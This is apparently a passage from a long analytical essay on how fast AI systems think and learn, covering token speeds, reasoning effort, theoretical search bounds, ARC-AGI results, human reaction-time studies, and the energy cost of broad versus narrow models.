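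The method worked with long short-term memory, a type of recurrent network with cells that hold values over many steps. The other recurrent designs the researchers tried failed even on simple logical functions. After training on 128 quadratic functions, a network with 5,373 weights could learn a new one from about 35 examples without changing its weights. That training took 25,000 passes through the functions, with 100 to 1,000 examples of each, or between 320 million and 3.2 billion examples in total. All of it happened before the network was in use, so it doesn't slow the network's answers.

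Younger, Hochreiter and Conwell examined the trained networks and found methods suited to the particular tasks. A network that learned logical functions gave each of the 16 possible functions a binary code across four memory cells. The network for quadratic functions produced a signal that shrank with each example, probably so that early errors had more influence. Such shortcuts help to explain the speed, but they also limit the networks to the family of problems they trained on, which is much narrower than what the theorem covers.

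Later work extended the result to behaviour that changes over time. Klos, Kalle Kossio and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical learning of dynamics*, trained networks in advance and then fixed their weights. The networks quickly learned to generate new patterns of activity by imitating a teacher, and kept producing them after the teacher's feedback stopped.

Large language models can also learn from information in their input while their weights stay fixed, which is called in-context learning. For example, a model given a few examples of an invented code can often apply the code to a new word. What it learns is held in the intermediate results it stores for the text, and is lost when the text is gone. This process may not resemble backpropagation, but that doesn't affect the delay. The user waits while the model processes the examples, and replies get somewhat slower as the text grows. The model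 doesn't need a separate updating step before it can continue, so the main premise of the case for a large slowdown is false, at least for this kind of learning.

### A thousand steps for every spike

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* calculates that transistors have a 10,000-fold speed advantage over neurons. A transistor that switches a billion times a second can switch 10 million times between the spikes of a neuron firing 100 times a second. The supplement allows 1,000 transistor operations in a row for each spike, which reduces the advantage from 10 million to 10,000. It calls this allowance generous because it supposes that 999 other influences alter the spike's strength one after another.

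The thousand steps cover only the passage of the spike, not the computation that determines whether the neuron fires. According to the supplement, there is no consensus on how many transistors that computation takes, but it would be surprising if it needed well over a thousand further steps in series, because biological computation tends to be parallel. Another thousand steps would halve the advantage to 5,000.

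Learning can go into the same sum. The supplement's simplest machine can't learn because its circuits fix which neurons fire next, but fixed-weight networks show how to get round this. The strengths of the connections become values in memory, and the wiring contains the rule for updating them. The advantage is then:

speed advantage = 10 million ÷ (steps in series per spike)

If each spike needed 2,000 steps for firing and transmission and another 10,000 for updating connections, the machine would still be about 830 times faster than a brain. It would lose this advantage only if learning took nearly 10 million sequential steps per spike. The number of connections doesn't affect this figure as long as each has its own circuit and they all update at once.

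That condition is very demanding, since the brain has trillions of connections. Today's chips share a limited number of arithmetic units among all of a model's weights and have to fetch the weights from memory. An A100 takes about 7.8 milliseconds to read 8 billion weights. A fast neuron fires every 10 milliseconds, which is enough time for 10 million transistor steps, but reading the weights takes up most of that interval. The speed at which a model produces text is a better guide to how fast it thinks, since a forward pass is not equivalent to a spike. But the comparison shows how a machine can lose much of the transistor's speed advantage before it learns anything.

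The supplement presents its argument as a claim about what physics allows, and that claim therefore still holds when learning is added. The argument is much weaker as an estimate for any existing machine, mainly because of the time spent moving data.

### Searching without knowledge

Everything so far assumes that someone already has a learning method to run. Turing's self-altering machine would still have to find better instructions, and the theoretical results on finding them are much less encouraging.

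Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, build on a result by Leonid Levin and Ray Solomonoff, two pioneers of algorithmic information theory, which measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it. Levin's universal search can solve any problem whose answers a computer can check, such as finding a proof or writing code that passes a set of tests. It runs every possible program in turn, a little at a time, and checks whatever they produce. Short programs get more time than long ones. A program of l bits receives about 1/2^l of the total, so each additional bit halves its share. If the best program for the task has l bits, then:

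time for universal search ≤ 2^l × time for the best program

The multiplier depends on the length of the best program, not on the size of the problem, so in theory a completely general solver is only a constant factor slower than the ideal specialist. In practice the constant is usually too large to be practical. Suppose the specialist takes a thousandth of a second. If its program is 20 bits long, universal search is about a million times slower and takes 17 minutes. If the program is 100 bits long, the search is about 10^30 times slower and would take billions of times the age of the universe. Almost every useful program is longer than 100 bits, which is only about a dozen characters of text.

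Parallel hardware helps with the short program because the trials don't depend on each other. A million processors could cut the 17 minutes to roughly the specialist's time, but no conceivable number would help much with the 100-bit program.

Marcus Hutter, another theorist of general problem-solving, reduced the multiplier to about five. His algorithm, from the early 2000s, splits its time between searching for mathematical proofs that a program solves the problem correctly within a certain time, comparing those guaranteed times, and running the fastest program it has found. For large enough problems, it takes about five times as long as the best program that has such a proof. But its running time also includes a constant for finding the proof, which grows exponentially with the proof's length. For a proof of 1,000 bits, the constant would exceed 10^300 steps. No real problem is large enough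 to make that constant negligible, so the factor of five has no practical use.

Real learners avoid these figures because they already know something. Solomonoff observed that experience lets a solver describe new solutions more briefly, by reusing parts of old ones. A programmer who already has a sorting routine can refer to it by name instead of writing it out. Achille and Soatto turn this into a theorem about the greatest speed-up that past data can provide:

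log₂(speed-up) = bits of information that the data share with the solution

Each bit that past data share with the solution halves the search. If past data supply 80 of the solution's 100 bits, the factor falls from 10^30 to about a million. If they supply 95, it falls to 32. On this account, storing a great deal of knowledge makes a general system fast, which is almost the opposite of the idea that a general mind is slow because it holds so much.

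The theorem gives the best possible speed-up, which actual training may not reach. The information in the source of the data limits that speed-up. If a 30-bit program could describe the process that generated all the training data, learning from the data could never make a system more than about a billion times faster. The theorem also covers only tasks whose answers can be checked reliably. It measures time by the number of steps a system takes, but each step may take longer if storing more knowledge requires a bigger network.

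Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with enough computing power and no penalty for time can find answers by brute force without learning anything useful. They call such systems savants and recommend measuring success per unit of time or computation. A high score on a test with no time limit is therefore weak evidence that a system would solve unfamiliar problems quickly.

People cope with unfamiliar problems because evolution and education have given them a lot of knowledge. Running an existing learner on fast hardware takes much less computation than acquiring that knowledge, and if the learner has as much relevant knowledge as a person, it can keep most of its speed advantage. Speed alone is a poor substitute for knowledge. A machine 10,000 times faster than a person makes up for only about 13 missing bits, so a person who knew 16 more bits of the solution, or two typed characters,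 would probably finish first.

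## How fast AI systems think, and how much longer hard problems take

A processor's clock ticks about a billion times a second, but a leading language model typically generates about 50 tokens a second, or one for every 20 million ticks. The 10,000-fold advantage over people that some forecasters derive from transistor speeds is therefore a poor guide to existing systems. The actual advantage matters because a 20-fold slowdown would erase a 20-fold lead, but would still leave a machine with a 10,000-fold lead 500 times faster than people.

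### From a clock tick to a token

Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, worked out where the ticks go. The post appeared on the forum LessWrong on 29 January 2024. Its example is Nvidia's A100 chip, and it gets from the clock to the token in five steps:

1. One tick lasts about a nanosecond, a billionth of a second.
2. Fetching a number from the nearest store on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and from the next nearest 200 to 350.
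3. With these delays and the time needed to launch the work, even the smallest matrix multiplication, the operation that passes numbers through a layer's weights, takes about 4.5 microseconds.
4. A multiplication big enough to use the chip efficiently takes about 100 microseconds.
5. A typical large model has about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that must run in order, so a forward pass needs about 200 in a row.

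time per token = 100 microseconds × 200 = 20 milliseconds

That allows 50 tokens a second for any single reply, however many requests the chip handles at once.

Using the chip efficiently requires 100 microseconds per multiplication, but an owner could trade some efficiency for speed. At 4.5 microseconds each, 200 multiplications would take 0.9 milliseconds, enough for about 1,100 tokens a second. An A100 couldn't supply a large model's weights that quickly, since it needs 7.8 milliseconds to read even 8 billion of them. Faster memory, or splitting the weights across more chips, would bring the higher speed closer. Erdil's 50 tokens a second is therefore better understood as an economical speed than as a physical limit.

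Erdil also considered the brain's total computing capacity, which one estimate puts at about 10^15 operations a second, similar to an Nvidia H100. A forward pass of a leading model at the time took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so hardware with the brain's capacity could in principle run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second. Erdil concluded that current models did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense, and recommended comparing total arithmetic instead. But total arithmetic measures throughput, while someone waiting for an answer cares about how long it takes. A person can't write 1,000 words a second, even if their neurons perform 10^15 operations in that time.

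### The replies

Commenters on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* mostly accepted its arithmetic but disputed its conclusions. An engineer who works on chips for running AI models proposed giving every weight its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100 has, but the engineer estimated the model would run one to two million times faster than a brain.

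Erdil answered that signals need time to cross so much silicon. A chip with 10^15 circuits would cover about two square kilometres, and the speed of light would limit its clock to roughly 300,000 ticks a second. Later layers would also have to wait for earlier ones. The engineer replied that a real design would use perhaps 10,000 separate chips with optical links, with groups of chips each handling one layer. Even 300,000 ticks a second is 300 times the rate the engineer assumed for the brain, so Erdil's objection would reduce the possible speed advantage but not remove it. The engineer conceded that nobody would build such a machine soon, because slower systems that share their hardware earn more from the same silicon and electricity.

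Another participant thought that keeping memory close to the circuits that do arithmetic would help sooner. Chips like those of Cerebras, an American company, do this to shorten the distance data travels. The participant expected at most a hundredfold gain in operations per second over an ordinary processor of similar area, but a much larger improvement in latency.

A broader objection was that AI does everything it can do at all "far far faster than humans". Erdil replied that the size of this advantage varies widely. He estimated that a fast typist produces about one word a second and a language model about 20, while computers multiply 32-bit numbers at least 10 billion times faster than people do. He thought the difference reflected a general trade-off, in which serial speed tends to fall as a system becomes more general and takes on more complex tasks.

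This is close to the claim that general intelligence reduces speed, but the comparison can't establish that claim. People are exceptionally slow at multiplying ten-digit numbers and fairly quick with language, so differences in human speed account for part of the gap between 10 billion and 20. The calculator and the language model also differ in size, design and the difficulty of their work, and Erdil's figures don't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of breadth.

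Erdil gave chess as a counterexample. In 1997, he said, programs on home computers needed orders of magnitude more time to think to play at the level of the best players. Another commenter doubted that extra time would have been enough, because people were far better than the programs at choosing which moves to examine. Erdil also suspected that the objection was biased, because people tend to say that a machine "can do" a task only once it beats the best humans, and by then it is usually fast as well.

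One participant proposed comparing speeds only on tasks that both people and AI systems can complete. By that standard, language models in 2024 were already 10 to 100 times faster than people. The participant warned that future systems might use long searches to improve their answers, and could then be slower than people on hard problems, though still faster on easy ones.

### Token speeds since 2024

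The ordinary speed of leading models is still close to Erdil's estimate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, writes 45 to 49 tokens a second in a benchmarking firm's tests, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports 52.8 tokens a second for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. Neither company has disclosed its model's size. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights for each token, writes 78.1 tokens a second, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro Gets Refreshed*.

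But these models can run much faster. In August 2026 OpenAI's *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026) announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, another model of undisclosed size, could write up to 750 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. This was up to 14 times its standard speed, which implies that it normally writes roughly 54 tokens a second. OpenAI offered the service only to selected customers at first. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion-parameter AI model* (2026) reports that Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion weights, wrote 981 tokens a second on Cerebras chips. That was 6.7 times the speed of the fastest provider using graphics processors (about 146 tokens a second) and 23 times the median (about 43).

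At 981 tokens a second, each token takes about a millisecond, one-twentieth of Erdil's figure. Fast systems can get some of their gain from speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large one checks them in a single pass. Erdil assumed one pass per token. Whether or not it contributed here, the participant who expected locality to cut latency was right, and the chips remain programmable.

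Laboratories also sell extra speed as an option. In February 2026, Anthropic offered a version of Claude Opus 4.6 that ran 2.5 times faster for six times the normal price (Willison, 2026). Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* describes a fast mode for a newer model that is also up to 2.5 times faster but costs twice as much, at $80 instead of $40 per million output tokens. Anthropic does not give the size of either model. Smaller batches probably explain much of the higher price, since fewer users share the cost of each chip.

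Using a smaller or simpler model can also increase speed, but it lowers quality. In Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.1 vs Claude 4.5 Haiku*, Haiku generates 109 tokens a second and scores 17 on the firm's intelligence index, while Fable 5.1 generates 65 and scores 53. Anthropic has not published the size of either model. OpenAI said its GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, whose size is also undisclosed, could generate 1,000 tokens a second. When Willison asked it and the regular GPT-5.3 Codex to draw a pelican on a bicycle, the regular model was much slower but drew a much better pelican.

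The writer Gwern, in *LLMs can be faster*, argues that today's services are a misleading guide to how fast a human-level AI could be, because no law of nature ties its thinking to human speed. The Cerebras results support that view. As early as October 2024, only nine months after Erdil's post, Cerebras had run Llama 3.1, a model with 70 billion weights, at 2,000 tokens a second. Even at that speed, a clock that ticks a billion times a second ticks half a million times for every token. Gwern's argument is strong as a claim about what engineers might build, but Erdil's estimate still describes what most customers get well.

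### Why hard problems take longer

The wait for an answer also depends on how many tokens the model writes. A reasoning model writes out working before it answers. It may try an approach, find a mistake and start again, and each of these attempts adds tokens that the user may never read:

waiting time = (tokens of working + tokens of answer) ÷ tokens per second

A model that generates 50 tokens a second and writes nine tokens of reasoning for each token of its answer delivers the answer at an average of five tokens a second. Harder problems generally need more reasoning, and many models let the user choose how much effort to allow.

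Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6 Astra at five effort levels on an index of nine evaluations covering coding, science, office work and factual knowledge. The last column comes from a separate measurement and shows how long a user waits for the first token of an answer.

| Effort | Score | Minutes per task | Output tokens for the whole index | Tokens a second | Wait for first answer token |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
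| Low | 43 | 3.1 | 10.3 million | 49 | 3 seconds |
| Medium | 52 | 6.6 | 18.2 million | 46 | 6 seconds |
| High | 55 | 8.0 | 25.6 million | 48 | 37 seconds |
| Extra high | 55 | 9.4 | 32.3 million | 47 | 97 seconds |
| Maximum | 57 | 19.2 | 54.3 million | 45 | 200 seconds |

Token speed hardly changes from row to row, but the time per task rises sixfold. The first doubling of time, from low to medium effort, adds nine points to the score, while the last doubling, from extra high to maximum, adds only two. The average cost of a task rises from $1.42 at low effort to $6.24 at maximum, according to Artificial Analysis.

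Artificial Analysis' *Comparison of Models* defines time per task as output tokens divided by output speed, so these times cover only the model's output and exclude any wait for other software to finish. At low effort, the smaller GPT-6 Luna takes 0.6 minutes per task.

AI models can need different amounts of thinking to reach the same accuracy. Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) found that the two models scored equally on an earlier version of the index, but Astra's cost per task was about 40% of Fable's. Better training can evidently replace some of the step-by-step reasoning.

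The table also suggests that difficulty slows these systems more than generality does. The same network, with the same breadth, can start an answer in three seconds or think for more than three minutes. A general model is slower when it reasons at length about something a specialist would know at once, but the delay comes from the extra tokens. If a model spent all of a 19-minute task generating tokens, hardware 14 times faster would cut the time to about 80 seconds.

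### Unfamiliar puzzles

The ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system handles puzzles it has not practised. The first two versions build on Chollet's work on intelligence as skill acquisition. Their puzzles show the solver a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must infer the rule and apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), between two and ten members of the public attempted each task in the second version, ARC-AGI-2, and at least two solved it without special training.

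In the 2025 contest, 1,455 teams submitted programs, and the best solved 24% of the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks at a computing cost of $0.20 per task. The organisers limited spending to encourage efficient methods, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* gives the budget for such contest entries as $50 for 120 tasks, or about $0.42 each. According to the same source, extra thinking time typically helps less and less. General models without a spending limit have since nearly solved the test. ARC Prize's *Results* lists a score of 95.8% for GPT-6.2 in November 2026.

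The third version, ARC-AGI-3, is closer to learning on the job. It puts the system in an unfamiliar interactive game, where it must work out how the game behaves by acting and watching what happens. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that in July 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in a run that cost about $25,100, while Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% for about $20,700, so spending alone did not determine the scores. GPT-6 scored 99.95% in September, eight weeks after GPT-5.6's result.

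A well-designed system around a model can also lower the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho, built by Jens Lehmann, Andrei Aioanei and Sahar Vahdati, which scored 100% on the public demonstration games in July 2026 for $2,986. Tycho keeps one growing conversation for each game. It can also have a separate builder write a small program that models the game, then test that program against what it observes. Developers can study the public games in advance, so this score is not directly comparable with scores on hidden games. Still, the design shows that a system can learn through notes and programs without changing the model's weights.

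ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* also counts the actions Astra took on each level it completed, and Astra needed fewer than the human baseline. An action count measures how much experience a player needs. Faster hardware can't speed up that part of learning if the game responds slowly. The count doesn't measure time, because a model may write thousands of tokens between actions. A player that needs half as many actions but takes ten times as long over each would still finish later, unless the game itself was slow.

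### Whole tasks against the clock

Speed on whole jobs is harder to compare because people and models divide their time differently. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra took about 40 minutes per task and scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer through its screen. GPT-5.6 Sol took about 75 minutes and scored 65.7%. Astra's 40 minutes is not obviously superhuman, since it would be faster than a person who needed two hours for the same job but slower than one who needed half an hour.

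OpenAI goes further for everyday computer use. It reports that Astra, with improved supporting software, finishes tasks on another test, Mind2Web, 1.9 times faster than GPT-5.6 Sol, and says Astra can handle many time-consuming errands "faster than you can". Only the second claim compares the model with its users, and it gives no ratio that could replace the 50 or 10,000 in a calculation of the machine's lead.

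Counting output alone makes AI systems look much faster. One commenter on Erdil's post calculated that 50 tokens a second is about five lines of code a second, or 18,000 an hour, and estimated that this was over 100 times an average developer's output. The commenter acknowledged that models in 2024 could write little except routine code at that rate. Erdil replied that quality has to count too. GPT-4 took longer than GPT-3.5 to produce each token, but he considered that it thought faster on any task that required real thought. Models can now do far harder programming, but they use much of their output for planning, checking and correcting, so counting tokens or lines still overstates their lead over human developers.

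Learning overhead matters more when a model's speed lead is small. Suppose a job takes a skilled person an hour and a model 19 minutes, about Astra's average at maximum effort, which makes the model about three times faster. If learning tripled the time for everything the model did, it would need 57 minutes and its lead would almost vanish. The same overhead would reduce a 50-fold lead to about 17-fold. The argument that general intelligence will lose its speed advantage therefore doesn't require an enormous overhead for hard problems on ordinary hardware. The argument is much weaker for the same model on faster chips, because a 14-fold increase in speed would more than offset a threefold slowdown.

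Faster chips speed up only the part of a job that the model does itself. If a 40-minute task involved 30 minutes of thinking and 10 minutes of waiting for websites to load, making the thinking 14 times faster would reduce the total to about 12 minutes, a little over three times faster overall. OpenAI describes a similar limit in its own research, where staff commonly run a batch of experiments overnight and examine the results in the morning. With Ultrafast, they see the work moving towards several rounds a day, although the experiments themselves still take time.

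Physical work widens the gap between how much faster an AI thinks and how much sooner it finishes. Another commenter on Erdil's post imagined an AI that could do a decade of engine design in a day. Building the candidate engines would take a month and testing them another month. Ten rounds would take the AI about 20 months and people 100 years, so the AI would finish about 60 times faster, even though it thought 3,650 times faster. A third commenter expected a future AI to found and run a company 10 to 100 times faster than a person, except where it had to wait for other people.

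AI systems can also split long jobs among many agents working at once. Anthropic says Claude Fable 5.2 can work on engineering problems for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of itself or other models that each handle part of the job. Extra agents shorten the wait only when the work can be divided among them.

### Quick and slow thinkers among people

Studies of human intelligence give some support to the idea that better minds are faster. *Learning how network structure shapes decision-making for bio-inspired computing* (Schirner, Deco and Ritter, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of 172 studies with 53,542 participants that found strong correlations between general intelligence and short reaction times. The tasks used to measure reaction time are so simple that people would rarely make a mistake if they had enough time.

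Schirner and colleagues found the opposite pattern on hard problems, in data from 1,176 young adults who had taken an untimed test of 24 increasingly difficult pattern puzzles. People with higher general intelligence did better on two simple speed tests, with correlations of 0.43 and 0.25 (1 is a perfect match). But they took longer over the puzzles they answered correctly, with a correlation of 0.50 between intelligence and response time.

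The test's design alone might have explained that result. The test stopped after five wrong answers in a row, so better solvers reached harder puzzles, which take everyone longer. Schirner and colleagues therefore compared times on each puzzle separately. High scorers were faster on the first eight puzzles and slower on the other sixteen.

Guessing could still explain part of the difference, because the puzzles are multiple-choice and the comparison includes only correct answers. A weaker solver who gives up on a hard puzzle and guesses correctly is recorded as faster than a stronger solver who works out the answer. The study shows that people who do well on hard problems spend more time on them, but not that they would need more time than others to reach the same solution by reasoning.

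To look for a cause, the researchers built computer models of 650 participants' brains from scans of their wiring and activity. In the simulations, networks with more synchronised regions took longer to decide but made fewer mistakes. The effect was weak in the participants themselves, with a correlation of 0.13 between how closely the activity of their brain regions matched and how long they took over correct answers. The mechanism is plausible, but it explains little of the difference in speed between people.

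*Evolutionary shaping of human brain dynamics* found a similar trade-off in a simulation of human and chimpanzee brains. The human network made more accurate choices when it had a long time to process the evidence, but the chimpanzee network did better over short periods. This result also comes from models of brain wiring.

People also take longer on hard problems, so a model's relative speed advantage shrinks only if its time grows by a larger factor than a person's. For example, if a person takes ten seconds on an easy puzzle and two minutes on a hard one, their time rises twelvefold. If the model's time rises only sixfold, its advantage doubles.

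## Whether broad models cost more to run than narrow ones

Hard problems slow a language model down because it writes more tokens. Breadth could also slow it down, by increasing the computation needed for each token. A model that can translate Portuguese, discuss tax law and play chess still contains all three skills when a user only wants a spelling corrected.

### Why breadth might need a bigger network

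Suppose, using invented figures, that a network needs a billion weights to handle English and another ten million for each skill. A narrow model with one skill then has 1.01 billion weights, and a broad model with a thousand skills has 11 billion. At two operations per weight, the narrow model does about 2 billion operations per token and the broad model about 22 billion. For a single user on an A100 chip, reading the weights takes about 1 millisecond for the narrow model and 11 for the broad one. The broad model has a thousand times as many skills but is only about 11 times slower, because all its skills use the same billion weights for English. The extra computation a broad model needs therefore depends heavily on how much its tasks have in common.

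Scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs, give a rough idea of the real cost. Kaplan and colleagues found in 2020 that a model's error in predicting general text fell slowly as the number of weights N grew, provided that it had enough training data:

error ∝ 1 ÷ N^0.076

General text covers nearly every subject, so predicting it well is a crude test of breadth. Doubling the number of weights cut the prediction error by about 5%, and using ten times as many cut it by about 16%. If size were the only way to improve, each further 16% reduction in error would require ten times as much arithmetic per token.

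That formula is now mostly of historical interest. In 2022 DeepMind's Chinchilla, with 70 billion weights, outperformed the company's Gopher, with 280 billion, after training on more than four times as much text. Chinchilla needed a quarter of Gopher's arithmetic per token. Longer training happens once, before anyone uses the model, and it can let a model with fewer weights perform as well as a larger one while producing every reply faster.

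A dense model performs the same steps for each token whatever the task, so it uses about as much energy on an easy request as on a hard one of the same length. *Towards Sustainable NLP* (2025) compared the energy used to summarise news articles with the energy used to repeat their first three sentences, and found a difference of less than 1.3% when input and output lengths were equal. A broad model is therefore most wasteful on simple tasks that a tiny network could do.

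### Energy and price on the same task

*Power Hungry Processing* (Luccioni, Jernite and Strubell, 2023) measured 88 models, including eight multi-purpose ones, on Nvidia A100 chips. A small sentiment classifier emitted 0.32 grams of carbon dioxide per 1,000 queries. BLOOMz-7B, a multi-purpose model with 7 billion weights, emitted 4.67 grams on text classification, about 15 times as much. All the models ran on the same electricity supply, so the carbon figures also show relative energy use. The ratio was smaller for summaries, where the narrow models emitted 4 to 10 grams and the broad ones 20 to 30.

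Luccioni and colleagues give two reasons. A classifier chooses between a couple of labels, while a generative model picks a word from its whole vocabulary. The broad summarisers were also larger, with up to 11 billion weights against at most 600 million. But the largest Flan-T5 model used only 3.2 times as much energy as the smallest, despite having 50 times as many weights. The measurements included the idle power of the machine's other seven chips, which probably made the difference in energy look smaller.

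Two later studies report both the quality and the cost of each system. In *Comparing energy consumption and accuracy in text classification inference*, Zschache and Hartwig (2025) sorted public comments on where Germany should store nuclear waste into 14 categories, and repeated the test on other kinds of text. In *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, Valdes Gonzalez (2026) compared GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 with small language models from the BERT family, each tuned for one task.

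| Task | Narrow model's score | General model's score | General ÷ narrow cost | Equal quality? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of short texts | 94.4 (BERT) | 94.4 (Claude, with examples) | 77 (price) | Yes | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Sentiment of film reviews | 94.8 (RoBERTa) | 96.1 (GPT-4o) | 26 (price) | General slightly better | Valdes Gonzalez |
| Nuclear waste comments | 57 (linear model) | 51 (Qwen 2.5 72B) | 400 (energy) | Narrow better | Zschache and Hartwig |
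| News topics | 83 (linear model) | 88 (Llama 3.1 70B) | 16,000 (energy) | General better | Zschache and Hartwig |
| Sentiment classification | Not matched | Not matched | 15 (carbon) | Only roughly | Luccioni and colleagues |

The ratio of 16,000 is the least reliable. The narrow program finished so quickly that the measuring software could only estimate its energy use. The narrow program had also trained on 200 labelled examples of the task, while the general model received only instructions. The ratio of 77 comes from the best-matched pair, but it compares prices, and the price a company charges for a general model includes profit.

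Nearly half of Claude's cost in that comparison came from the examples in its prompt. Without them, the cost fell from $600 to $327 per million texts, but the score also fell, from 94.4 to 91.8. Claude had to process the examples again with every text, whereas the tuned model had already learned from its examples during training.

Delay doesn't follow cost closely. On the short texts, BERT typically answered in 147 milliseconds and Claude in 1,109, but on the film reviews, GPT-4o took 345 milliseconds and RoBERTa 622. Valdes Gonzalez ran the narrow models on two ordinary processor cores and reached GPT-4o through OpenAI's own service. OpenAI's better hardware made the broad model faster, though it was still 26 times more expensive.

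Zschache and Hartwig's test used more nearly equal hardware. The linear model sorted 189 comments in 1.6 seconds on one H100 chip, and Qwen took 164 seconds on two. The broad model took about a hundred times as long as the narrow one, but it still needed less than a second per comment, which is faster than an official could read one.

### Equally general models can differ as much

General models differ so much in energy use that it is hard to attribute the whole gap to breadth. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, ran 86 models on seven tests of knowledge, science, mathematics, coding and other skills. Google's Gemma-4-26B-A4B scored 79.5 and used 49 watt-hours, while one version of IBM's Granite scored 77.6 and used 1,307 watt-hours, about 27 times as much. The number of tokens a model wrote predicted its energy use better than the number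 of weights it used per token, which was only a weak predictor.

Granite reasoned at length before answering and Gemma did not, which accounts for some of the difference. Yang and Armour compared 44 pairs of runs, each pair using the same weights with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on multiplied energy use by about 3.7 on average and raised the typical score by 4.5 points. Eight of the pairs scored lower with reasoning on, partly because some models reached the output length limit before finishing.

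Other measurements give much larger ratios. *Where Do the Joules Go?* (2026) reports that one model used 95 joules for a conversational reply and 2,192 to solve a problem. The solution took about 11 times as many tokens, and each token used about twice as much energy because long texts leave room for fewer users at once. Fortune (2025) reported that a later project led by Luccioni found that reasoning models used 30 times more energy on average than models without reasoning. Unlike Yang and Armour's pairs, that average compares different models as well as different settings.

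Science News' *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* reports that a standard version of Qwen 2.5 was about as accurate as a reasoning model with 70 billion weights but produced less than a third of the carbon. As with delay, most of the extra carbon comes from longer reasoning, not from breadth.

### Chess specialists and general models

Chess is the clearest case where a narrow system is both better and cheaper to run. Players' strength is measured in Elo points, and a player rated 400 points higher than an opponent should score about ten times as much. The chess programs Stockfish and Leela had ratings of 3652 and 3444 in April 2026, according to *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026). The best general model on chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, Gemini 4 Carbon, is rated about 2243, and GPT-6 Astra is rated 1996.

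These ratings come from different scales, which affects the numbers. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026), in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, rated their chess model, Queen, at 2697, while *CHSM8* (2026) rated it at 2354 using another method. But a gap of more than 1,000 points is too large to be explained by differences in scoring. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* also says that specialised engines would beat every leading general model "without a doubt".

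The difference in computation is larger still. Leela's network has 240 million weights and plays at a nearly superhuman level without searching ahead. It represents the board as 64 tokens, one for each square, so a move takes about 2 × 240 million × 64 = 31 billion operations. In the game tests of *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (2026), GPT-6 Astra played less well than Leela and used about 6,500 tokens per turn. OpenAI has not disclosed Astra's size, but a model that used 49 billion weights per token, as DeepSeek V4 Pro does, would need about 640 trillion operations for a turn of that length, or about 20,000 times as many as Leela.

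At Astra's usual speed, 6,500 tokens take more than two minutes. *CHSM8* timed a small chess model at 24 milliseconds per move, or 759 milliseconds when it also searched ahead. A person playing a slow game might also think for two minutes, so here a general model is no faster than a person. Much of the extra time goes to working through the position in words, which the specialized models don't do.

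A general system can avoid that loss by building a specialist. In *Do programming languages still matter to your AI coding agent teammate?* (2026), general coding agents wrote chess engines that reached about 2100 Elo, and two of them beat a solid engine written by a person. The top engines remained more than 1,000 points stronger. Once an agent has written such a program, each move takes only the computation the program needs, so the agent's breadth adds no delay.

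### Three ways to separate breadth from running cost

A mixture-of-experts model splits parts of each layer into many blocks of weights, called experts, and a small built-in selector picks a few of them to process each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion weights per token, which takes about 98 billion operations. A dense model of the same size would need 3.2 trillion, roughly 33 times as many. The full set of weights is still available for other tokens.

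The owner still has to store all the weights. At one byte each, 1.6 trillion weights fill twenty 80-gigabyte chips. Sharing those chips among users is also harder. Suppose each token goes to 8 of 256 experts at random. A single user's token needs 3% of the experts, but a batch of 100 tokens will need about 96% of them, and each expert will handle only about three tokens. The chips then have to read nearly the whole model but do little computation with each expert. Breadth now mainly increases the memory a model needs and the number of users needed to run it efficiently, with a much smaller effect on the arithmetic behind each reply.

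Routing applies a similar idea to whole requests, by sending easy ones to a small model and hard ones to a large model. Take Valdes Gonzalez's prices of $7.79 per million texts for BERT and $600 for Claude, and suppose that BERT can handle 90% of the requests:

cost per million = $7.79 + 10% × $600 = about $68

Here every text goes first to BERT, which passes those it labels with low confidence to Claude, and the bill falls by a factor of nearly nine. An easy request takes 147 milliseconds, and a hard one takes 147 + 1,109 = 1,256, or 13% longer than if it had gone straight to Claude. The saving depends on how well BERT's confidence matches its accuracy. If BERT mislabels a hard text with high confidence, the user gets a wrong answer, and if it passes on half the texts, the bill rises to about $308.

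In distillation, a large general model (the teacher) answers many examples and a small model (the student) trains on those answers, so the developer pays for the large model up front rather than on every use. At Valdes Gonzalez's prices, Claude could label 47,000 short texts for about $28. A BERT model trained on those labels would then save $592 per million texts compared with Claude, so the labelling would pay for itself after about 48,000 texts. Training would raise that number somewhat, and the student would copy some of Claude's mistakes. Valdes Gonzalez's BERT trained on the dataset's own labels, so it may have scored a little higher than a BERT trained on Claude's labels would.

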